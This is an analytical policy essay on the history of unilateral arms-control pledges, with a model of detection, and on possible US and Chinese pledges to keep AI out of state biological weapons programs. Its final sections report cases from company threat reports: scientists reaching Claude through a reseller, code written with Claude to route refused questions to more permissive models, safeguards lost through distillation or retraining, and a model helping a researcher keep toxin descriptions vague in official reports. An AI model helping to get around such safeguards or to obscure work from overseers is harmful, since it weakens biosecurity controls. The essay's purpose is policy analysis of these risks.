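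| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Six months from the start of the review | A treaty after 29 months, which the Soviet Union secretly violated | Stocks destroyed, plants converted | Declared US stocks, but not secret laboratories | 57 years | Still in force |
| Soviet no-first-use pledge, 1982 | Unknown | None from NATO | None | Ambiguous exercises and alerts | 11 years | Russia dropped it |
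| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Seven weeks | None | None | Explosions | 19 months | Ended after a US test |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Three weeks | Eight days | Thousands of warheads withdrawn, many destroyed | Emptied bases and ships, but not warheads in bunkers | Up to 35 years, depending on the weapon | Partly in force |
| National test halts since 1991 | Varied | Nearly five years for all five powers | Laboratories turned to simulation | All but very small explosions | 30 years for all five, at least openly | In force, with US charges of small Russian and Chinese tests |
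| Detargeting, 1994 and 1998 | About eight months for the US–Chinese statement | Same day | Computer settings | Nothing | 32 and 28 years | Still in force |
| Pledge against commercial hacking, 2015 | Under four weeks from the sanctions threat | Same day | None | Break-ins that victims detected | Disputed | The United States accused China of breaking it in 2018 |
| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | One day after the US withdrawal announcement | None | None | Deployed launchers | 6½ years, by Russia's account | Russia ended it |
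| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Five months after a Russian test | None from Russia or China | None | Debris in orbit | About 4 years | Still standing in early 2026 |
| New START ceilings, 2026 | Offered four and a half months before expiry | No formal US reply | None | Launchers, but not the warheads on them | Ten months at most | Unclear |

### Announcements are quick, but matches often are not

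Where the dates are public, governments took between a day and about eight months to go from a proposal or decision to an announcement. Treaties usually take longer. START took nearly a decade to negotiate, and its successor, START II, had been before the Russian parliament for more than two years when Bunn and Rhinelander wrote in 1997. But a treaty can be fairly quick if both governments want it. New START took less than two years from the first talks to entry into force.

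The wait for a rival to respond is much less predictable. In six of the thirteen cases, the main rival never publicly matched the pledge. In four (the fissile material cuts, the PNIs, detargeting and the hacking pledge), it publicly matched the pledge within about a week. The governments had privately worked out three of these exchanges beforehand. The exception was the PNIs in 1991, when the rival learned of the announcement a few hours in advance and responded within days.

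Bidgood and Revill compare the Soviet test halt of 1985, the PNIs and the US renunciation of biological weapons to find what makes the other side more likely to reciprocate. Besides sacrifice and private contact, they stress timing. The American and Soviet weapons programs were at different stages in 1985, but both had finished by 1991. They conclude that a state should act when the two sides are at similar stages of modernization and build on a recent success, as Bush did two months after signing START. They also find that responses often come late and in an unexpected form. They caution that three cases, all American or Soviet, can support only hypotheses.

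The other cases support the advice about private contact better than the advice about sacrifice. Johnson and Khrushchev gave up little in 1964, as did the presidents who detargeted their missiles, yet both exchanges were quick. Nixon gave up a working arsenal, and the Soviet Union responded with a treaty and a larger secret program. A sacrifice may persuade a rival that doubts a pledge but would prefer mutual restraint, but it only makes cheating safer if the rival wants the weapon for itself.

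2026 is a poor time for unilateral declarations on nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China are in one sense at similar stages, since all three are modernizing their forces, but each would lose most by stopping at this stage. Bidgood and Revill expect money and political support for these programs to level off in the medium term, and think unilateral steps could then become useful again.

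The US pledge on satellites shows that a promise can attract many followers without winning over the main rivals. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile, leaving a large cloud of debris. The following April the United States promised not to carry out such tests. More than thirty other governments have since made the same promise, and the UN General Assembly backed the idea in December 2022. Sarah Erickson writes in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed it, and that in 2025 Italy proposed considering a legally binding version. Russia and China responded negatively.

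Most of the governments that joined the US pledge have never had an anti-satellite weapon, so they gave up nothing. The United States gave up little, because it had already destroyed a satellite in 2008 and the pledge covers tests but not possession or use. Erickson notes that the US pledge has had only one UN resolution, while Russia has brought its own promise, not to be the first to place weapons in orbit, to the United Nations every year since 2014. She thinks similar repetition would strengthen the US pledge.

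In the same annex, Tong Zhao argues that Russia and China now resist US proposals that they might accept from someone else. He suggests that the United States encourage other countries, particularly in the Global South, to take the lead. This might remove the objection to who makes the proposal, but Russia and China would still have to decide whether to keep the option of testing.

### Why some pledges lasted

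Four explanations seem plausible: the state no longer wanted the weapon, the rival could detect a breach, the pledge was hard to undo, or relations were good. Each fits only some of the cases.

Lack of interest in the weapon explains the US record on biological weapons and nuclear artillery. The same reasoning explains why Russia dropped the Soviet no-first-use pledge once its weaker army made first use more attractive. But the argument is circular if the only evidence that a state did not want a weapon is that it kept its promise. For the US biological program there is independent evidence, because officials had concluded before Nixon gave the weapons up that they had little military value.

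The test halts count against this explanation. Bush objected to the moratorium Congress sent him in 1992, and France and China each insisted on final tests before stopping. All three governments evidently saw value in testing, yet none has openly tested since 1996.

The worldwide monitoring network is an obvious reason, since a full-scale test would be impossible to hide. But large explosions were also conspicuous in 1961, and that halt collapsed in less than three years. Khrushchev had no need to hide his tests because he was ready to end the halt openly. Visibility discourages a state from cheating while the other side holds back, but it has much less effect on a state that is prepared for the other side to stop holding back. A pledge can also last when violations are hard to detect. No rival could be sure of finding a small US biological weapons program, and nobody can see where a missile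 is aimed.

Some measures, such as the elimination of US nuclear artillery, have probably lasted partly because they are hard to reverse. But some of the longest-lasting pledges are easy to reverse. A state that has pledged not to target another can retarget its missiles in seconds, and China could withdraw its no-first-use pledge with a press release. Russia went to the effort of bringing tactical warheads home from Belarus in 1992, yet it announced in 2023 that it would station some there again. Making a measure hard to reverse may mainly delay its reversal.

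Relations between the rivals explain the least about durability. The United States kept its renunciation of biological weapons through the tensions of the early 1980s. Rabia Akhtar points out in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that India and Pakistan have kept the test moratoria they declared after their 1998 tests, despite repeated crises and without a treaty between them on testing. Conversely, the Soviet Union was expanding its biological program in the early 1970s as its relations with the United States improved, and Russia dropped no-first-use in 1993, when it was on unusually good terms with the West.

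Good relations seem to matter more for getting the other side to match a pledge than for making the pledges last. Gorbachev had known Bush for years by 1991, whereas in 1985 most of Reagan's officials hardly knew Gorbachev and assumed the worst. A severe crisis can also end a pledge that a government already has reasons to abandon, as the confrontation over Berlin did in 1961.

Lack of interest therefore explains more cases than any other factor. Among the cases where states still wanted what they had given up, the national halts to nuclear testing are the clearest lasting success. A large test would be obvious, and the United States has selfish reasons not to test first. The Soviet Union still wanted biological weapons too, but it could hide them and cheated from the start.

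Thirteen cases are too few to separate these explanations properly, and they are not a fair sample. Most are well-known pledges, and nearly all involved the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia. Bunn and Rhinelander list several exchanges from the 1960s that are missing from the thirteen, such as announcements that neither superpower would put nuclear weapons into orbit and secret withdrawals of some troops from Germany. Governments must also have considered many pledges that they never made. Several of the thirteen are still in force, so nobody knows how long they will last. If a state has broken one without being detected, that pledge is wrongly counted as a success.

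### An illustration of the detection problem

A simple model can illustrate how much detection a pledge needs. Its numbers do not come from any real case.

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth *b* a year to a state, and that secret cheating would add *g* a year. Each year the rival has a probability *p* of detecting the cheating. Once it does, restraint ends and the state gets nothing from it in later years. A benefit next year is worth *d* times as much as the same benefit this year, where *d* is less than 1.

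A state that always keeps its pledge gets a total of *b*/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats gets *b* + *g* this year, but it carries on into the next year only if it escapes detection, so its expected total is (*b* + *g*)/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)). Keeping the pledge pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

*p* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*)/(*bd*)

This is the earlier inequality, *p* × *L* > *G*, with *G* equal to one year's gain from cheating, *g*, and *L* equal to the value of all the future restraint that the state would lose, *bd*/(1 − *d*).

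If *d* is 0.9 and cheating is worth twice as much as restraint (*g* = 2*b*), *p* must be at least about 0.22. If *d* is still 0.9 but *p* is 0.05, *g* must be below 0.45*b*.

An impatient government is harder to restrain. If *d* is 0.5, as it might be for leaders who expect a war soon, *p* must be at least *g*/*b*. If *g* is also 2*b*, even certain detection is not enough to restrain the government.

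A yearly detection chance of 0.05 means an average wait of twenty years. Seventeen years passed between the Soviet signature of the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1989 defection of Vladimir Pasechnik, who revealed the scale of the secret program. This suggests that a low figure is realistic for biological weapons, although one case cannot establish a rate and Western governments had suspicions well before he defected.

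The model's assumption that detection always ends restraint is optimistic. If the rival responded to only one in five detected breaches, each year of cheating would carry only a *p*/5 risk of a response. With *d* = 0.9 and *g* = 2*b*, no level of detection would then be high enough to deter cheating. Nixon's renunciation had this weakness as a way to influence Moscow because it was unconditional.

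False alarms weaken the incentive to keep a promise, because a state that keeps it may lose the benefits anyway. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the rival wrongly concludes that an honest state has cheated and ends restraint. In the example with *g* = 2*b*, the detection probability needed then rises from about 0.22 to about 0.37. The US charge about a Chinese test in 2020 shows how an ambiguous signal could lead a rival to end restraint, whether or not the charge is true.

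A high cost of restarting the program, by contrast, discourages cheating. If *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.05 and *g* = *b*, cheating would be worth about 3.8*b* more than honesty over time, so a one-time restart cost above that amount would remove the temptation. Converting a weapons plant to other work can therefore make up for some weakness in detection, provided the state is not hiding another plant.

All of this concerns secret cheating, not a government that openly ends its pledge because its circumstances have changed, as the Soviet Union did in 1961.

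### The end of the INF Treaty and the moratorium that followed

In the model, an inspected treaty mainly raises *p*. It can also raise *L*, because a government that breaks a legal commitment may damage its other agreements. But a government can leave a treaty, and the inspections may end before the treaty does.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two countries had destroyed these missiles by May 1991, and the right to inspect each other's sites lapsed ten years later. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied violating the treaty. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended six months later, after 31 years in force.

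Russia declared its moratorium the day after the US announcement. It promised not to deploy such missiles in any region, including Europe, until US missiles of the same kind appeared there. Dmitry Stefanovich, in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, recounts how Moscow tried to win support for the moratorium. In September 2019 President Vladimir Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen countries. In October 2020 he added a statement about the 9M729 and said Russia was ready for mutual inspections. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022.

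The US government had left the treaty because it believed that Russia already had the 9M729 missile in service. If that was true, the moratorium was false from the first day. Russia had displayed the missile to foreign representatives in January 2019, but most NATO governments ignored the event. The display could not have settled the dispute anyway, because the dispute was about the missile's range. Mutual inspections might have settled more, but the two sides never discussed what inspectors would see.

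Stefanovich says that Russia did not deploy such missiles on a meaningful scale between 2019 and the middle of 2025. He acknowledges that Russia may have lacked the industrial capacity, in which case the moratorium restrained very little. The United States, meanwhile, developed and tested its own missiles and temporarily deployed some abroad. Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025, and in December it deployed the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, in Belarus.

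Four months is very little time to introduce a new missile, but Russia had already fired one at Ukraine in November 2024. The moratorium covered deployment but not development, so Russia could prepare without breaking it, much as the Soviet Union had prepared for its 1961 tests. The condition about US missiles also gave Moscow a ready-made reason to end it.

### New START and the ceilings after it

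New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Each side could check the other's numbers through inspections and regular exchanges of data. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, ending the inspections and exchanges, but said it would still observe the numerical limits, according to Defense News' *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty foreign minister says* (2026). For the treaty's last three years, its limits therefore depended on little more than the two governments' statements.

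On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to the New START limits for one year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump at first called this a good idea. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) cites the Russian foreign ministry as saying on 4 February that the United States had never formally responded, whereas a Reuters article in Internazionale, *Russia says it won't breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026), says that Trump declined. The treaty expired on 5 February, and Trump wrote that day that he wanted a new and better one.

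Six days later, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits anyway, "but only as long as the United States does not exceed" them (CBS News, *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*). US and Russian representatives had also reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding during talks in Abu Dhabi. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but US officials did not. In March, Stefanovich thought the United States also seemed to be informally observing the limits.

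Either side could quickly exceed the limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* explains that the 400 US Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead each but were built for three. Filling them all would add 800 warheads, more than half the treaty's limit. Knox (2026) estimated in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also estimated that Russia could quickly add hundreds of weapons.

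Reversal is therefore physically easy, and relations are bad. Any restraint that remains is better explained by a lack of immediate interest in reversal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, both countries planned their modernization programs on the assumption that neither would exceed New START levels, but without an agreement both are likely to plan for the worst. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told a Senate committee in February that an informal arrangement would still be useful. She was worried that the United States might face a rapid Russian increase while also dealing with China's buildup, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reported. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department, however, said that the United States had warheads in reserve that it could deploy if the president ordered it.

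The loss of inspections makes Lavrov's condition hard to apply. Each country can count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. Russia might miss a US increase, or abandon the limits over one that had not happened. The treaty's inspectors could count the warheads on selected missiles. This was the treaty's main advantage over a pair of declarations, and the two countries had lost it three years before the treaty expired.

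By November 2026 Russia's allies were regretting that nobody had carried out its proposal. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported this as the view of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance. A week later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint statement in Shenzhen, but it set out no steps toward limits on arsenals, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observed. Trump told Fox News the same day that China would agree to stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do.

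According to Kommersant, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries. He allowed that the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer. Putin had offered to keep the limits for one year, so the offer will run out in February 2027 unless Russia extends it.

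## What US and Chinese pledges on AI and state biological weapons programs could say

The drafters of a pledge on AI and biological weapons must first decide whose weapons it covers, because governments and individuals would use AI differently. A terrorist or a lone individual usually lacks training, so even an explanation of standard laboratory methods could help. A government with a biological weapons program already has scientists and laboratories, so it would want AI to speed up routine work or to help with harder work, such as designing a pathogen that existing vaccines do not stop.

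The United States and China both want to keep biological weapons from terrorists, and neither has much to gain if the other fails, so cooperation against terrorists mostly requires coordination. A pledge about state programs would instead limit what each government's own soldiers and scientists may do. Most of what officials and experts have written for the two governments on AI and biology concerns terrorists and other private users.

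### What the two governments have said

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He also called on every country to stop developing biological weapons. The proposal was unexpected because the United States had resisted formal verification of the treaty since 2001. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) noted that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant". He wrote that no expert expected AI alone to solve the verification problem, but he urged BWC members to use the political attention while it lasted.

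A month later the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "some countries and non-state actors" were pursuing biological weapons, but it named no countries. It also recalled that it had renounced these weapons unilaterally in 1969. Like Trump's speech, the statement presents AI as a way to enforce the ban, and neither contains a promise about how the US government will use AI itself.

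The US government gave more detail on 15 December, at an event during the annual BWC meeting in Geneva. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno of the State Department. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by a long-time observer of the treaty, he suggested using AI to help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, detect attacks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI.

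The United States submitted no working paper on the idea, and the observer concluded that Trump had no concrete system in mind. CBW Events, which publishes reports on BWC meetings, also found that much was unresolved, but took DiNanno's attendance as a sign of political interest. DiNanno quoted Nixon's warning about the seeds of mankind's destruction from his 1969 announcement, but left out the hope Nixon expressed next, that the American example would contribute to peace.

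BWC members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty in 2022. It failed to finish its work in December 2025. Its August 2026 session ended with a brief procedural report and a draft still under revision, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The next session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

China asks for formal verification. Its disarmament ambassador told the same UN committee in October 2025 that a verification mechanism was "the most effective means" of ensuring compliance (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian*). He raised AI only in connection with chemical weapons. To address the misuse of biology, he recommended the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. In November, a Chinese government policy paper called for a negotiated, legally binding protocol to the BWC (quoted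 in CBW Events).

China's AI Safety Governance Framework treats biological weapons as a problem of private misuse. A government-backed standards committee published the framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The revised version warns that extremists and terrorists could learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly warns that "malicious actors" could use AI to make dangerous pathogens. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes Xi's offer to Trump in September 2026 to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. As reported there, the offer did not specify any weapons or users.

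The two governments' positions on verification would be hard to combine in a treaty. China wants a negotiated protocol, while the United States has offered technology but no draft text. Parallel declarations could avoid the dispute, because neither government would have to accept the other's idea of verification. But neither appears to have publicly promised not to use AI in biological weapons work, so one would have to go first or they would have to prepare the promise together.

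### Proposals from outside government

The closest thing to a joint US–Chinese text on AI and biology is a seven-point statement that two private organizations issued in February 2026 after a series of unofficial expert talks. The organizations were the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US group, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). Their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) calls for technical safeguards on AI tools for biology and mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers. It also says nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules.

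The statement's declared purpose is to "prevent non-state actors from misusing modern biology". This focus probably made agreement easier, since neither side had to discuss its own government's laboratories. It also means the measures would do little against a state program, because a government can buy its own machines for making DNA or order a company to fill its requests. The most useful part for parallel declarations is the provision under which DNA screening rules would be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". Each country would pursue the same goal under its own law.

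American experts have proposed government talks in similar terms. An early article in The Diplomat (2024) raised concerns about AI tools for biological and chemical weapons falling into "the wrong hands". Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, came closest to the wording of a pledge when they urged the two countries to seek common ground so that AI would "not facilitate the acquisition of biological or chemical weapons by bad actors". "Bad actors" could include a government, but nothing else in their article suggests they meant one. They also wanted the talks to build a common understanding first, without negotiating specific outcomes.

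Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends technical talks on a short list of model risks, including the risk that models make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to create or deploy. That could cover help to governments as well as to terrorists. But the paper treats the risk as a technical problem with AI models, which is only part of the problem if the user is a government that can change the model.

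In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith accepts that some states may pursue biological weapons but argues that no state benefits if powerful biological AI models spread unchecked. He therefore recommends that the US and China cooperate on the risks from models anyone can download, and leaves state weapons programs aside.

In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, written on the day Xi met Trump at the White House, Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, argues that suspicion between governments in one area tends to spread to others. US politicians and AI executives talk about keeping China away from the most powerful AI, which some of them also describe as a danger to humanity. Chinese leaders who hear this could change their view of what the United States intends to do with biology, whatever it says to reassure them. Paxton urged Trump and Xi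 to begin work on AI and biological weapons at once. If he is right about the danger, a pledge about state programs would be useful mainly for reassuring the other government, which a pledge about terrorists would not do.

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) considers calls for a new agreement unrealistic. He argues that governments would first have to share a sense of danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he sees little willingness in China or Russia to discuss AI risks seriously. He would start by asking what existing agreements such as the BWC need. He also warns that China might enter negotiations to slow US progress, and says it proposed limits in past conventional arms talks that would have covered US weapons but not its own.

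The two governments announced their AI dialogue a few weeks after Lewis wrote, which slightly weakens his point about Chinese unwillingness. Parallel declarations would also avoid the long negotiations he expects to fail. But his warning about one-sided limits applies even more strongly to such declarations, because each government would write its own and could leave out the work it most wants to protect.

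No published proposal seems to ask the United States and China for matching promises to keep AI out of their own biological weapons programs.

### What a pledge would add to the treaty

One reason for the lack of proposals may be that the BWC already covers most of what such pledges would say. Article I applies whatever tools a state uses, so a government that designs a biological weapon with AI violates it. BWC members have confirmed at successive review conferences that the ban extends to new science. Article III covers help to others, and Article IV covers private companies.

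A pledge that only repeats what the Biological Weapons Convention already requires could do harm. If the United States and China pledged not to use AI for biological weapons, others might infer that this had been allowed until then. A government that later withdrew its pledge might claim that it had regained some freedom to use AI this way. A new pledge should therefore begin by stating that the convention already applies.

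The Biological Weapons Convention's negotiators dropped a British proposal to ban research, so a state might argue that designing a more dangerous pathogen on a computer, without making it, is only research. This loophole matters more as AI lets scientists do more of the work before they enter a laboratory. It is also unclear when an AI company's ordinary service counts as assistance to a weapons program. Knowingly helping a weapons laboratory clearly does, but selling a subscription to an institute that hides its purpose is a harder case. Article IV requires governments to prevent such assistance but lets them decide how.

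BWC members also exchange annual declarations, which include information on biodefense programs. The forms do not ask about AI.

### An illustrative pair of declarations

The text below is illustrative, and neither government has proposed it. Each would issue it separately, opening with a sentence that affirms that the BWC already prohibits any use of AI to develop biological weapons.

1. No part of our government will use AI, or ask others to use it, to design, make or improve biological weapons. This includes work done only on a computer.
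2. We will require AI developers in our country to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from helping any state's biological weapons program, including our own.
3. Military and other government users will have no exemption from biological safeguards on AI models, including models that the government builds itself. If defensive work requires looser safeguards, they will apply for access on the same terms as civilian researchers.
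4. We will publish a report every year on how we have carried out these promises.

| Clause | Who must act | What it adds to the BWC | What withdrawal would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use in a weapons program | Armed forces, intelligence agencies, government laboratories and their contractors | Puts weapons design on a computer clearly inside the ban | An announcement, but the BWC would still apply, and leaving it requires three months' notice |
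| No help from developers | AI developers and the agency that regulates them | A duty to prevent help that a developer does not intend | Repeal of the rule, or a quiet end to enforcement |
| No government exemption | Agencies that buy or build AI models, and their suppliers | Limits on government access to AI, which the treaty does not mention | A new contract or internal order, perhaps secret |
| Yearly public report | One agency with authority to collect information from the others | Public information on AI in biodefense | A missed deadline |

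Under the first clause, as under the treaty, whether work is allowed depends on its purpose. A biodefense scientist could still ask an AI model which mutations would help a virus escape a vaccine, if the aim were to improve the vaccine. Nixon's secret order of 1969 made a similar exception. A stricter clause could ban certain tasks whatever their purpose, such as using AI to make a pathogen more contagious. This would be closer to the simple limits that Schelling preferred, and a single document describing such work could prove a breach. But it would stop some research that might help prepare for a natural epidemic, and neither government is likely to accept that restriction if its rival drafted it.

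Both countries already have laws that partly cover the second clause. In the United States, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to knowingly assist a foreign state in acquiring biological weapons. China's Biosecurity Law of 2020 forbids giving others any help in developing them. The clause adds a duty for developers to look for help they did not intend to give. A developer might have to test a model's biological abilities before release, check who is asking for looser safeguards, and report suspicious use.

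Developers find it harder to recognize a state program than an amateur. Paxton describes how Anthropic, a US AI company, judged intent in cases of possible misuse that it disclosed in September 2026. The company considered technical signs, such as whether the work involved a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, along with information about the user, including their country, research experience and institution's credibility. In one case, the company's filters did not stop its Claude model from supplying information because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen. A state program could easily look credible by these standards, especially if it worked through a nominally civilian organization, as the Soviet program did with Biopreparat.

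The second clause would also affect the two countries differently. Many leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer can't check users or cut them off later, so it has to apply any safeguards before release, by testing the model and withholding it if it is too dangerous. Although a government can repeal its rule on such models, it can't recall a model that other states have already downloaded. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a test in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than US models did. American officials would probably see the clause as overdue, while Chinese officials might see it as an attack on their companies' way of doing business.

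The words "including our own" may be the hardest to accept. They would require a developer to refuse its own government, and the developer would need legal protection to do so. Without those words, the clause would not cover the government most able to compel the developer to help.

The third clause covers the users who would run a state program. Filters on a public chatbot do not stop a military laboratory that has an unfiltered version. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a research institute's internal use. US agencies buy AI under contracts and can negotiate different terms from other customers. Biodefense scientists sometimes need looser safeguards, since filters that block dangerous requests also block some vaccine research. The clause allows for this but makes access depend on the work and on a review,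 so working for the government would not be enough by itself.

The yearly report would be the easiest promise to break gradually, as Russia's dwindling reports on its tactical weapons and the gaps in US biodefense declarations suggest. The reporting clause should therefore set out the minimum each report must cover, such as the number of government projects with looser safeguards, who approved them, and what rules the government issued for developers that year. The report could leave out dangerous technical details, but it would be public, whereas a state can restrict its BWC declarations to other members.

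### Putting the pledges into domestic law

Each government could carry out its declaration through domestic orders, as both already do under the trade truce, and the legal forms could differ as long as they produced the same restraint. In the United States, an executive order or national security memorandum would be the fastest way to carry out the first, third and fourth clauses, because the president can use it to direct federal agencies, but a later president could revoke it just as quickly. President Biden set a precedent in October 2024 with a memorandum that barred the use of AI to get around existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. He and Xi made their statement on human control the following month, as Nover (2024) reported in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. A statute would take longer, but it could impose penalties on private developers under the second clause and would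 be harder to undo. In China, the internet regulator and other ministries could bind developers with a joint rule, as seven agencies did for generative AI in 2023. Civilian ministries do not command the armed forces, so the first and third clauses would need an order from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, or a regulation it issued jointly with the cabinet. The two countries' definitions, starting dates and minimum contents of the reports should match, and both governments should publish their orders. If China kept its military order secret, US officials would have only the declaration to cite.

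## Whether each side could believe and keep pledges on AI and biological weapons

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program for years, although satellites could photograph its many facilities. Work with AI is even less visible, because scientists can do it on a computer in a closed laboratory. A rival that learned of the work might still be unable to tell whether it was meant for defense or offense. Each government already suspects the other, and some experts doubt that an agreement would be useful.

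### What a rival could see

A scientist's questions to an AI model leave a record only on the computers that handle them, so access to that record depends largely on who runs the model.

| Where a government laboratory gets its AI | Who could record its use | Who could cut it off | What the rival could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company in the rival's country, reached through a reseller | The company, unless the service keeps no data | The company, until the user opens another account | Whatever the company tells its government |
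| A company in its own country | The company | The company or its own government | Almost nothing |
| An open-weight model on its own computers | The laboratory | Only its own government | The model, but not how the laboratory uses it |
| A model the government built | The government | The government | Nothing |

A company that runs its own model can keep logs, block dangerous requests and ban users. These controls help a government enforce its own pledge but do little to reassure a rival. If a US military laboratory misused an American model, the evidence would be in the United States, and the Chinese government would have to trust the US government to look for it and report it.

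Scientists sometimes use a rival country's AI models, and the rival may learn something about their work as a result. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher in China, with links to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, who used its Claude model to write software for suppressing air defenses. The researcher also connected the software to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but it had no control over the second model. The case did not involve biology, but a biological laboratory could make the same arrangement.

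Open-weight models are harder to control than closed ones, but their built-in safeguards are easier to check. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test whether it refuses dangerous requests, so US officials could judge the developer's safeguards without Chinese permission. But a laboratory with its own copy can retrain the model to remove the safeguards, and nobody outside would know.

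Safeguards can also be lost through distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic accused several Chinese developers of covertly distilling Claude, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July 2026. It said that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of the exchanges concern biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so its warnings deserve some caution. If it is right, a US developer could obey every domestic rule and still unintentionally strengthen a model that a foreign weapons laboratory runs itself.

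### What the September 2026 threat reports found

The same Anthropic report, published on 10 September, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before.

In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was planned for a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that kept no record of the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator then used Claude to write much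 of the code for sending questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them, and described this as a fix for excessive refusals.

The other cases varied in how much help the scientists got:

- One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on bird flu. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined this person to two of its weakest, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical.
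- A customer of a reseller had a much stronger model draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour.
- Two scientists in state-supported programs worked on toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices from making known weapons, so they let most of this work through.

One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of the substances vague in official progress reports.

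Anthropic did not find a weapons program. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The scientists' secrecy is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic does not serve their countries, so even a vaccine researcher there would have to disguise their location to use Claude. The toxin researcher's vague reports are more suspicious because the researcher was hiding the substances from readers of an official document, but programs also keep unpublished results confidential for ordinary reasons.

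The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. But the article also referred to "several potential plots", a stronger claim than any Anthropic made about the scientists' aims. If Anthropic had named China or the United States, politicians in the other country could easily have treated the cases as proof of a violation.

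Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out two days before Anthropic's findings. Nathan Paxton of NTI summarizes Google's biological case as a single user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. This user's aim seems much clearer, but stating it so openly may make it less likely that the user was part of a state program. Anthropic observes that users who state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, whereas a government laboratory would have scientists who knew how to describe the work as medicine.

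Many scientists in such a program might not know its purpose. According to Anthropic, most researchers in Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the Soviet program, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Even a scientist's honest answer, or a complete record of their questions, might therefore reveal nothing.

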